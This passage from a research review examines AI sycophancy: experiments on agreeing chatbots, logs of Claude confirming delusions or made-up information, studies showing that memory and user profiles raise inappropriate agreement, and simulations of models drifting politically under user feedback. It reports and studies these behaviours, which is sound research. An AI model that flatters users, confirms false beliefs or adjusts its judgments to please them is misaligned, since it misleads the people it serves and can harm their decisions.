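The best evidence on repeated conversations comes from a three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeing AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. People in the three AI groups had 12 conversations, four a week, each with at least seven turns. They chose from 16 topics designed by the researchers. Each topic involved a possibly unwise action, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where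 uncritical approval could do real harm.

Among people who talked with the agreeing AI, certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. If agreement steadily increased certainty, they should have felt surer after the later sessions than after the first ones.

| Outcome | Agreeing AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
| Certainty about one's own perspective | No significant difference |
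| Intellectual humility | No significant difference (0.01 SD) |
| Rating oneself as better than the average person | No significant difference (0.06 SD) |
| Preference for friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 instead of 5.70 on a 7-point scale |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |

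The experiment did not detect an effect on self-ratings after twelve conversations, whereas in Rathje's study, one conversation with an agreeing chatbot made people rate themselves more favourably. The topics and comparison groups differed, but if the effect compounded, it should have been easier to detect after twelve conversations. Each group had about 340 people, so the experiment could have missed effects smaller than roughly 0.15 standard deviations.

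The agreeing AI did affect how people saw it and the other people in their lives. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But this shift appeared early and persisted, so most of it does not seem to have built up over the sessions. The only measure that rose from session to session was how well people felt the AI understood them, and it also rose with the neutral AI, though less steeply.

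This greater reliance could still affect attitudes in the long run. If people take more moral questions to an assistant that agrees with them and fewer to friends who might not, they will hear fewer objections. The study did not find that people spent less time with others, but it did not measure how often other people disagreed with them.

The experiment also did not follow a single opinion through twelve rounds of agreement. Participants chose a topic for each session, and the researchers measured certainty about that session's topic. A flat line therefore means that people were no surer about their topic after the twelfth conversation than they had been about a different topic after the first. In the fish example, by contrast, the user hears agreement with the same belief every time.

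The chatbot also had no memory of earlier conversations. Many assistants now remember what users have told them. Such an assistant could begin the fifth conversation by recalling the user's view and adding to the reasons it gave in the fourth, but it could also remind the user of a doubt they had expressed. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years.

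A closer test would have people discuss the same moral issue every few days, with the assistant's memory switched on for half of the participants. Researchers would measure extremity, certainty and moral conviction before and after each conversation. The measurements taken before each conversation would show how much of the shift from the previous one had lasted.

### Spirals in real conversations

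Records of real conversations let researchers study effects that would be unethical to cause in an experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations. The researchers looked for situations that could distort users' beliefs about reality or their value judgments. A conversation could distort beliefs about reality if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion or presented made-up information as fact. It could distort value judgments if users handed their moral judgments over to Claude, for example by telling it that they trusted only its ethical guidance.

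Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |

Moderate and severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8 per cent had the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. (The researchers counted actions as a third category, for instance when users sent messages that Claude had written for them.)

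Most of the patterns the researchers identified in distorted beliefs about reality escalated within a conversation. Users brought up a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and they built a more elaborate theory on top. This looks much like the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues modelled. But most conversations that distorted value judgments stayed at the same level. Users kept asking whether they or their partner were in the wrong, and Claude kept giving verdicts, but the moral claims didn't become more sweeping.

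This is some reason to doubt that moral judgments spiral as factual beliefs can. A verdict that a partner behaved badly has less room to expand than a conspiracy theory, which can always grow to include another conspirator. But the ratings describe how far a conversation could have distorted someone's values, not how extreme the user's attitude was. That attitude could have become more extreme with each verdict even though the questions stayed the same.

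The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, including some with users who had acted on a false belief that Claude had supported. They found no cases of distorted value judgments, but they could detect one only if the user recognized the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. They would have missed anyone whose values shifted without her noticing, or who regretted the change later and never told Claude.

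We also cannot tell from the logs what caused the changes they record. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him, and his suspicions grow over 40 messages while Claude keeps agreeing. Claude's agreement may have strengthened them. But he may have turned to Claude because he was already getting worse, and his suspicions might have grown just as much without it. The logs offer no comparison with similar people who talked with a neutral assistant or with nobody. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether he came back the next day with stronger beliefs.

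In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Assistants may have been doing more harm, but people may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles with Claude, or different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings. Even if the rise is real, it comes from comparing different conversations at different times, so it does not show that individual users became more extreme the longer they used the assistant.

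## Do people choose the AI that agrees with them?

If an agreeing AI shifts attitudes only slightly, its effect on society depends on how many people use one and how often. People generally like an AI that agrees with them better than one that argues back, but it is less clear that they want more agreement than an ordinary assistant gives. In an experiment where participants' choice could affect a later conversation, they wanted slightly less agreement than that.

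### Ratings after a single chat

Most of the evidence comes from questions that researchers ask right after a conversation. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, participants rated the quality of the AI's replies 9 to 15 per cent higher when it approved of their conduct than when it disapproved. They also trusted the approving AI's competence 6 to 8 per cent more and its integrity 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

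In the experiment on real conflicts, people who used the disapproving AI were probably still somewhat willing to return to it. They scored about 0.6 points lower on a 7-point scale than people who used the approving AI. If that gap is a 13 per cent difference, they averaged about 4.7, above the midpoint of 4. The experiments had no neutral group, so they cannot show whether approval attracted people or condemnation put them off.

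People may also say they would return to an AI and then not do so. The three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* partly tests this. Users of the agreeing AI found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than users of the neutral or challenging AI. This lasted throughout the three weeks, so it was not just novelty. But people who had to talk with the challenging AI were not significantly more likely to drop out, though a bonus for finishing all 12 sessions gave them a reason to stay.

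In the experiment by Song and colleagues, participants trusted an agreeing chatbot more than an opposing one, but not more than a balanced one. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the agreeing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. Only the opposing chatbot was reliably less trusted than the others, even though participants tended to praise its reasoning.

### Why an agreeing AI can seem unbiased

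Participants in Rathje's experiments consistently preferred the chatbots that agreed with them and chose to interact with those over the ones that argued against them. They also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the others as highly biased, although both kinds had instructions to take a side.

People could reach this judgment without any wish for flattery. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent sure that gun control is right, and meets a chatbot that is equally likely to be a good judge (right 90 per cent of the time) or a useless one (right half of the time). She should become 60 per cent sure that it is a good judge if it agrees with her, but only 34 per cent sure if it disagrees. If she had started out 95 per cent sure, the figures would be 63 and 22 per cent. People with strong moral convictions may therefore be especially quick to distrust an AI that disagrees with them. However, the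 woman overlooks the possibility that the chatbot would have agreed with anyone.

In a preprint, Cheng and colleagues report a different pattern for personal conflicts. Participants often described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", but users of the disapproving AI mentioned objectivity about as often. People may be more willing to accept that they behaved badly in a quarrel than that they are wrong about gun control. In one of the experiments, the effect of approval on people's judgments was also larger among participants who considered their adviser more objective.

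Flattery can reveal that an AI is trying to please its user. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment by Sun and Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbots differed in whether they adapted their opinion to the user's and whether they paid compliments or kept a neutral tone. People could often sense when a chatbot was trying too hard to please. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, agreement increased trust when it came without flattery. If so, people may find it hardest to distrust an assistant that takes their side without flattering them.

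### Choosing after trying several

In the last experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people compared chatbots directly instead of rating only one. The 500 participants, all American adults, described a personal situation on which they wanted advice. They then had a three-turn conversation with each of three AIs, one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging, labelled only as Models A, B and C, and chose which one to continue with. Of the participants, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeing AI, compared with the third expected by chance. The topic of the conversation and the order of the chatbots made no detectable difference.

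People who chose the agreeing AI were more likely than the rest to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging AI to call their choice the easiest to talk to. They were not more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

People might not have predicted this preference. In another of the experiments, 228 people rated how much different kinds of support would matter to them, either from an AI or from someone close to them. They expected emotional support to matter much less from an AI (by 0.77 standard deviations), and practical advice to matter about equally from both. But when people compared chatbots directly, feeling understood was a common reason for their choice.

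Still, 45 per cent chose an AI that did not take their side. The neutral AI was also unlike the assistants most people use, because the researchers had a second model remove any validating language from its replies. The majority who preferred the agreeing AI to this one might not have preferred it to an ordinary assistant.

### Do people want more agreement than they already get?

The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026). Each of 438 people picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

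People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. People liked the default model and enjoyed talking with it about as much as the validating one, and they engaged with the problem about as deeply.

The simplest explanation is that the default model was already agreeable enough. But with about 146 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

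Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people want even more agreement. After each conversation, participants rated its usefulness and enjoyability on a 5-point scale, then said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation. They knew that chatbots might differ in style, but not that some were more sycophantic. To give participants a reason to answer carefully, the researchers made one of these choices count for a randomly selected 1 per cent of them.

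| Outcome | More sycophantic version compared with ordinary assistant | GPT-5.2 compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.07 points lower | 0.18 points higher |
| Enjoyment | 0.03 points lower | 0.12 points higher |
| Choosing the same chatbot again | 1.5 percentage points lower | 5.6 percentage points higher |

On average, people chose to keep the same chatbot 65 per cent of the time. Extra sycophancy lowered that rate by 1.5 points, a small drop that was only marginally significant. If people strongly wanted more agreement, the rate should have risen. They cared more about which model they had, and preferred the newer one.

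People may have disliked the more sycophantic version because it gave them fewer facts, rather than because it agreed with them more. If so, a version that agreed more but gave just as many facts could still have been more popular.

### Money and personal troubles

These results look less contradictory when we compare what the agreeing AI was up against.

| Experiment | Alternative to the agreeing AI | Result |
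|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An AI that disapproved | Higher ratings for the agreeing AI |
| Rathje and colleagues | A counterarguing AI | People preferred and chose the agreeing AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral AI and a challenging AI | 54.6% chose the agreeing AI |
| Hall and Hart | A popular model's default behaviour | Little difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary assistant | Slight preference for the ordinary assistant |

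People prefer an agreeing AI less strongly when the alternative is more like an ordinary assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want.

However, the topics also differed. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks were decisions about money or puzzles with a right answer, where bad advice can lead to a worse result. Someone who asks about her marriage may care more about feeling understood. In the same experiment, people were less interested in consulting the AI about moral tasks than about others, and more interested when a task was complex or had a right answer. They seem to have consulted it mainly to get things right.

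Hall and Hart's participants discussed relationships and still liked the default model about as much as the validating one. This is some evidence that people's preference for an agreeing AI depends more on the alternative than on the topic. Neither experiment was about general moral attitudes. Someone who feels strongly about abortion might want more support than an ordinary assistant gives, especially if its usual answer sets out both sides. To find out, researchers would have to let people discuss such an issue with both an ordinary assistant and an agreeing AI, then choose between them.

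### No rise in sycophancy since 2024

If companies were competing to meet a demand for increasingly agreeable AI, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this trend in the first replies of the 102 other models they tested, from 17 companies. The earliest few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, the share of considerations supporting the user has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Judging by the reported p-value, a rise of more than about 1.5 points a year is unlikely.

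The comparison covers only questions from the experiment, so it could miss a rise in sycophancy on personal or political topics. In 27 per cent of cases, the AI that rated the replies found no considerations for either side. The researchers counted these cases as evenly balanced, which would make any real trend look flatter.

A flat trend also doesn't show that users are satisfied. Training on users' ratings may make models more agreeable while developers try to make them less so, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it keeps people using their products. These results are also consistent with that argument, since every model still favoured the user's side.

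### Choosing an AI by its politics

People may also choose an assistant because it seems to share their politics, whether or not it agrees with them on a particular point. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot. Among liberals, 88.8 per cent chose the left-leaning one, and among conservatives, 64.2 per cent chose the right-leaning one. But 75.4 per cent of moderates also chose the left-leaning one, so some people must have had reasons other than shared views for choosing it.

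*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid people for accurate answers.

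If Democrats and Republicans trust different models, people who followed their politics even when they were paid for accuracy may have picked the model they thought most accurate. People also returned to a model they had previously preferred 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. The researchers' calculations imply a rate of about 77 per cent when people saw brand names and 65 per cent when they saw neutral labels, so brand loyalty explains only part of this tendency to return.

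### What could happen if models learn from their own users

The rest of the study by Törnberg and colleagues involves no human participants. It is about what might happen if each company trained its model on feedback from its own politically lopsided audience.

First, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on feedback from simulated users. One copy's users were 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans, and the other's were the reverse. Each simulated user preferred whichever available answer was most popular with their party in real opinion surveys. The researchers then gave both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely.

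| Original model | Questions on which the two copies gave different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In all five runs with each model, the copies differed on average in the direction of their feedback. Some of the disagreement could be random, because the researchers didn't train any pairs on the same mix of users for comparison. A separate test with a smaller Qwen model gives a rough idea of how much. Its copies disagreed on 31.9 per cent of questions when they learned from separate feedback, and on 3.8 per cent when both learned from the whole population.

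These figures show what feedback can do under strong conditions, but they don't measure its current effect. The parties' choices in the human experiment were split much more evenly than 90 to 10. Gentler training also reduced disagreement, to 3.1 per cent for Qwen and 3.8 per cent for Mistral.

Next, the researchers simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four models. Users favoured models close to their own politics, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). After each round, every model moved towards the average view of its users, while a weaker force pulled it back towards the centre:

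New position = old position + 0.05 × (users' average − old position) − 0.01 × old position

In the main simulation, small initial differences between models grew because each model attracted users who pushed it further the way it already leaned. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own users. The effect also depended on how strongly people respond to small political differences between models. The main simulation assumed a sensitivity near the top of the range that the human experiment supports. Within that range, models drifted apart under some assumptions but not others.

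The simulated users never changed their views, so the simulation shows how models could become more partisan, not how people could. Under this formula, a model with a stable audience settles at five sixths of its users' average position. If its users average 0.32, it ends up at about 0.27. A user at 0.6 would then have an assistant more moderate than she is, and a user at 0.1 would have one further to the right. If users moved towards their assistant's position, the first would become less extreme and the second more extreme. The two political camps would still end up further apart than if everyone had used the same centrist assistant.

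## Does personalization lead an assistant to agree or to challenge?

Most popular assistants can now store facts about each user and draw on them in later conversations, so a single model can give liberals and conservatives different answers. In most tests, giving a model information about its user made it agree with them more. But the size of the effect ranged from zero to very large, and some kinds of personalization could also help an assistant argue with its user.

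### Four kinds of personalization

Suppose Omar thinks eating meat is acceptable, mainly because he cares about farmers' livelihoods. An assistant could adapt to him in at least four ways, and each could reinforce or challenge his view.

| What the assistant adapts | Reinforcing Omar's view | Challenging it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Praises his reasoning in the blunt style he likes | Puts an objection in the same blunt style |
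| Remembered facts | Mentions his cousin's dairy farm as a reason to keep eating meat | Recalls that he disliked how the farm treated its calves |
| Values | Agrees that livelihoods settle the question | Argues that farmers could earn more from other crops |
| Choice of evidence | Finds more figures that support his reasons | Finds figures that answer his reasons |

Tone probably has the least effect on how extreme attitudes become. In Rathje's third experiment, validation made conversations more enjoyable, but one-sided facts changed attitudes. The choice of evidence should therefore matter most, and it can make attitudes more or less extreme. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI chose evidence that answered each believer's own reasons. An agreeing AI could use the same skill to supply supporting facts the user hasn't heard.

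Memory and shared values do not inherently lead an assistant to agree with a person or to challenge her. The risk is that a model will use information about her to tell her what she wants to hear. Most of the research measures how often this happens.

### Does memory increase agreement?

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 38 American college students, who spent two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they would normally ask an AI and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten questions about everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Each question ended with wording such as "Was I wrong?"

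The models received no background, a student's conversation history, or a short memory profile based on that history. A judge model then checked whether each reply suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Replies with no criticism, without background | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
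| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Two models did not follow the pattern. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full history but not with the profile, and GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either. Llama's results are less reliable because it produced gibberish with more than a third of the histories, which the researchers had to exclude.

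It is also doubtful that knowledge of the user caused the increases. In the two models where the researchers checked this, agreement did not rise more when the model understood the student's personality better. Three models became more agreeable even after long conversations that contained nothing about the student. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions mattered more than the information.

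For political topics, accurate knowledge of the user did matter. The researchers asked two of the models to explain a policy on subjects such as abortion and immigration, and students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their own views. On average, the conversation history made no difference to the ratings. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when it had inferred nothing. Models could infer a student's politics even from conversations that rarely touched on the subject, and GPT-4.1 Mini described the views of 71 per cent of students at least somewhat accurately.

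### The user's profile or somebody else's

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested whether the profile has to belong to the user. It measured inappropriate agreement, meaning that a model failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. Agreement with a true claim or a genuine preference did not count. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement, each tailored to an invented user, and sent them to 14 models along with different kinds of background information.

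| Background before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 points |
| The user's own profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| Personal conversations without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| A long technical conversation | −1.45 points |

The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its increase in this study was at most 21.4 points, less than half the 45 that Jain and colleagues found. The studies used different questions and measures, but the instruction to personalize may also explain part of the gap.

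The models' agreement depended more on how receptive a user sounded than on the user's profile. When given no background on the user, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent from those who seemed open to it. People with strong moral convictions may often sound closed to disagreement, so assistants may object least to people who already feel most certain.

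Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for the source of this agreement in three collections of human ratings that developers can use to train models. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three collections, though replies were often equally agreeable. The researchers conclude that the ratings only weakly support the idea that people reward flattery, partly because much of the agreement was appropriate.

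The differences on contested moral and interpersonal claims are less reassuring. They were 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3 points, each larger than the overall difference in the same collection. Agreeing with a contested claim isn't necessarily a mistake, but a model trained on these ratings would learn to agree with users slightly more on moral controversies than on other subjects.

Developers also use AI models to rate replies, and apparently harmless instructions can lead these raters to reward agreement. In one study, researchers asked a model to write grading rules for values such as empathy and supportiveness. Its rules for "social harmony" favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model separately on the rules for each of 20 such values. On average, it agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared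 with 36.9 per cent after training on rules for the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and they found no consistent pattern when they picked values at random.

### Adviser or debating partner

Personalization can also make a model more likely to question its user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with descriptions of invented users, which covered traits such as age, education and personality but not moral or political views. A judge model compared each personalized reply with an unpersonalized one, so 50 per cent in the table means the description made no difference.

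| Situation | Quality the judge looked for | Personalized reply showed more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a personal conflict | Emotional validation | 64% |
| Judging a personal conflict | Acceptance of the user's framing | 51% |
| Giving personal advice | Emotional validation | 66% |
| Giving personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing | 27% |
| Debating | Openness to the user's position | 70% |

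The personalized replies were warmer in all three situations. But when users asked for advice, the models also questioned users' descriptions of the problem more often. For example, if an anxious woman asks how to get a friend to answer messages faster, a model with information about her anxiety can suggest that her worry about silence is the real difficulty. In debates, by contrast, personalization made models more accommodating.

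Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role, which was adviser in one task and equal in the other. But the tasks also differed in other ways. The researchers gave the model a position in the debates, which it could then soften, but gave it none in the advice task. A better test would keep the question the same and change only whether the user asked for advice or an argument.

Kelley and Riedl's results on personal conflicts seem to contradict Jain's. Both studies used posts from the same Reddit forum in which the community had blamed the writer, but Kelley and Riedl found no change in how the models assigned responsibility. They did not tell the models how to use the descriptions, which is further reason to think that an instruction to personalize, not just the presence of personal details, causes much of the agreement.

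Users may also find it harder than researchers do to tell warmth from agreement. Someone who reads three sympathetic sentences before a gentle objection may think the assistant agreed with her.

### Opinions and identities

A model can learn a user's politics from what she says about an issue, or guess them from the kind of person she seems to be. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated these two influences in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on invented news items about policy. The prompts included a first-person opinion, a profile of an American political group the user belonged to, both, or neither. Judge models scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

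Group profiles moved all 13 models towards the views typical of the group, even when the user had given no opinion on the issue. Stated opinions moved most of the models too, but the models that responded most to profiles tended to respond least to opinions (a correlation of −0.76 across the 13 models). For Llama 3.3, the difference between comments for left-wing and right-wing users was 4.6 points when it had only a profile and 10.3 when it had only an opinion. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the difference was 15.8 points with a profile. With only an opinion, it moved away from the user's view, and the difference was 5.2 points in the opposite direction.

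An assistant that adapts to a user's group can still disagree with the user. When a user from a conservative group expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and one other model still moved about 7 points to the right. Such an assistant would challenge the user, but only with the standard view of their own side. If people listened to it, those with unusual combinations of opinions might drift towards their party's position, and the parties' supporters would move further apart even though no assistant had simply agreed with its user.

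Fu and colleagues also recorded how often the comments left out one side's facts, the behaviour most likely to make attitudes more extreme. This happened in 9 per cent of comments without information about the user, 20 per cent with a profile, 28 per cent with an opinion and 39 per cent with both. Every prompt asked for an opinion on the news, which may have encouraged one-sidedness in all four conditions.

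A small study of ChatGPT suggests that political information about a user can affect its answers on other subjects. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up accounts for two invented users, one with typical Republican views and one with typical Democratic views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes. ChatGPT received these views through its memory or through the settings where users describe themselves. The researchers then asked eight questions on other topics from each account. ChatGPT's answers to the Republican mentioned "economy" and "local" more, while its answers to the Democrat mentioned "democracy" and "global" more. With so few users and questions, some of the difference could be random. If the political information did affect the answers, a user who never mentioned politics in that conversation would have little reason to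 suspect it.

### Six models on abortion

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested more recent models from six developers in 7,500 scripted conversations. In the conversations about abortion, the user gradually revealed a position, which ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal across conversations. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two judge models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal.

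| Model | Refused to take a position | Range of average positions across types of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate overall |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

The models adapted to users in different ways. GPT-5.5 almost always took a position and moved it towards the user's. Claude gave its own view in 35 per cent of answers to strongly conservative users, but in 3 per cent of answers to everyone else. When Grok took a position, it was conservative, and it was more restrictive for more conservative users.

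Even with these results, GPT-5.5 could bring users' views closer together. A strongly conservative user, who probably starts near 0 on this scale, would get answers averaging close to the midpoint. A strongly liberal user would get answers averaging 8.4, which may still be less extreme than her own view. If both moved part of the way towards those answers, the gap between them would narrow, though less than if both had received the same answers. DeepSeek's answers varied by about 8 points, which would leave much less room for convergence.

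The high refusal rates may also help keep attitudes from becoming more extreme, because an answer that sets out both sides can teach users arguments they haven't heard. But some models' replies had already favored one side before the user asked the question. DeepSeek's replies to users' final statements about abortion averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

Timoneda also asked about a trivial subject, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and all six models moved towards the user's taste. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six did not adjust their answers to the user. Contested moral questions fall between these cases, since they matter more than pizza but have no answer that developers can treat as settled. Behaviour can also change between versions of a model. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 accommodated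 only conservatives.

The audit tested the models outside their consumer apps, which may add memory and further instructions. Its users were also scripted, so it can't show whether a real person's views would have changed.

### Does a challenging assistant keep challenging?

A model that starts by opposing a user may move toward the user's view during the conversation. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, asked 266 Americans to consider a controversial question, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to take the opposite side. For half of these participants, the researchers also gave the model personal details, including the participant's opinion and reasons. A control group read a statement of the opposing case instead.

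| Average change on a 5-point scale, in either direction | Participants | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing statement | 0.75 | None |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Debating the chatbot did not change participants' opinions significantly more than reading the statement did. The chatbot's position shifted more than theirs, usually towards their side, which roughly halved the initial gap between them. It rarely changed sides but often became close to neutral. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much.

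Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalization amplified the changes on both sides, but the evidence for this is weak. Judging by the averages and spreads they report, the difference between 1.19 and 1.48 could be due to chance, and the difference between 0.87 and 0.93 almost certainly could be. The measure also counts a move towards the midpoint the same as an equal move away from it, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants became more extreme.

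Using personalization to challenge a user by answering her own reasons helps only if the assistant keeps answering them when she objects. In a simulation by Kelley and Riedl, a model was more likely to abandon its position over ten rounds when its opponent built arguments around personal experience, though a description of the opponent alone had no such effect. People discussing moral questions often argue from experience, and a good assistant should sometimes change its answer in response. But if a model abandons its position whenever someone tells it a personal story, users learn little about whether their argument was good.

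### Disagreement from a source that shares the user's values

An assistant that shares a user's values might persuade her more easily when it disagrees, since she can't dismiss it as an opponent. The most direct test so far found little advantage. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports experiments in which people rated how much they trusted political headlines before and after checking them with a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot. Each chatbot cited news outlets from its own side and described events from that side's perspective. The experiments also recorded which chatbot people chose.

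In the main experiment, 412 people used both chatbots. Trust rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale when a chatbot correctly called a headline true, and fell by 0.78 points when it correctly called one false. Whether the chatbot shared the user's politics made no difference for false headlines and a negligible difference for true ones.

The chatbot's politics mattered more when a true headline favoured the other side. People then accepted the headline less readily from a chatbot they saw as politically distant than from one they saw as only moderately different from themselves. A chatbot they saw as politically close had no clear advantage over either. An assistant may therefore find it more useful to avoid seeming hostile than to join the user's side.

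When the chatbots mistakenly called a true headline false, people's trust in it fell by about a point. People seem to have responded mainly to the verdict and the evidence, regardless of the source's politics, as they did in the conspiracy experiments. But trust in a headline is a belief about facts, and shared values might matter more when people disagree about what is morally right.

Research on moral reframing, or arguing for a position from the listener's values instead of the speaker's, gives more reason to expect this. *From Gulf to Bridge* (Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, 2015) reported six studies on issues such as same-sex marriage and military spending. Arguments were typically more persuasive when they appealed to opponents' moral values. For example, a conservative might respond better to a case for same-sex marriage based on patriotism than to one based on equality. People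 rarely argue this way unprompted, because their own values come to mind first. An assistant that has learned what a user cares about would have less difficulty finding arguments that appeal to that user's values.

Reframing may have only a limited effect. Argyle and colleagues found that tailoring AI-written messages to their readers added little, and people in Kim's experiment did not detectably change their positions after a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them. A moral argument can also make people less willing to compromise, as it did in Kodapanakkal's experiment. Reframing might therefore move someone to a more moderate position but make them less willing to compromise on it.

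### What developers tell their models

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable. A news article, *Openai chatgpt gpt 4o update sycophantic*, quotes OpenAI as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to change its training and instructions to reduce sycophancy. It also said that "a single default can't capture every preference" among 500 million weekly users, which is an argument for more personalization.

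In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI tried to limit what personalization could change. In ChatGPT and the company's other consumer products, personalization could alter "guidelines", the lowest level of rules, but not the rules above them. This is close to the distinction between adapting tone and adapting substance. In March 2026, the company also published tests of how well its models follow the document (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

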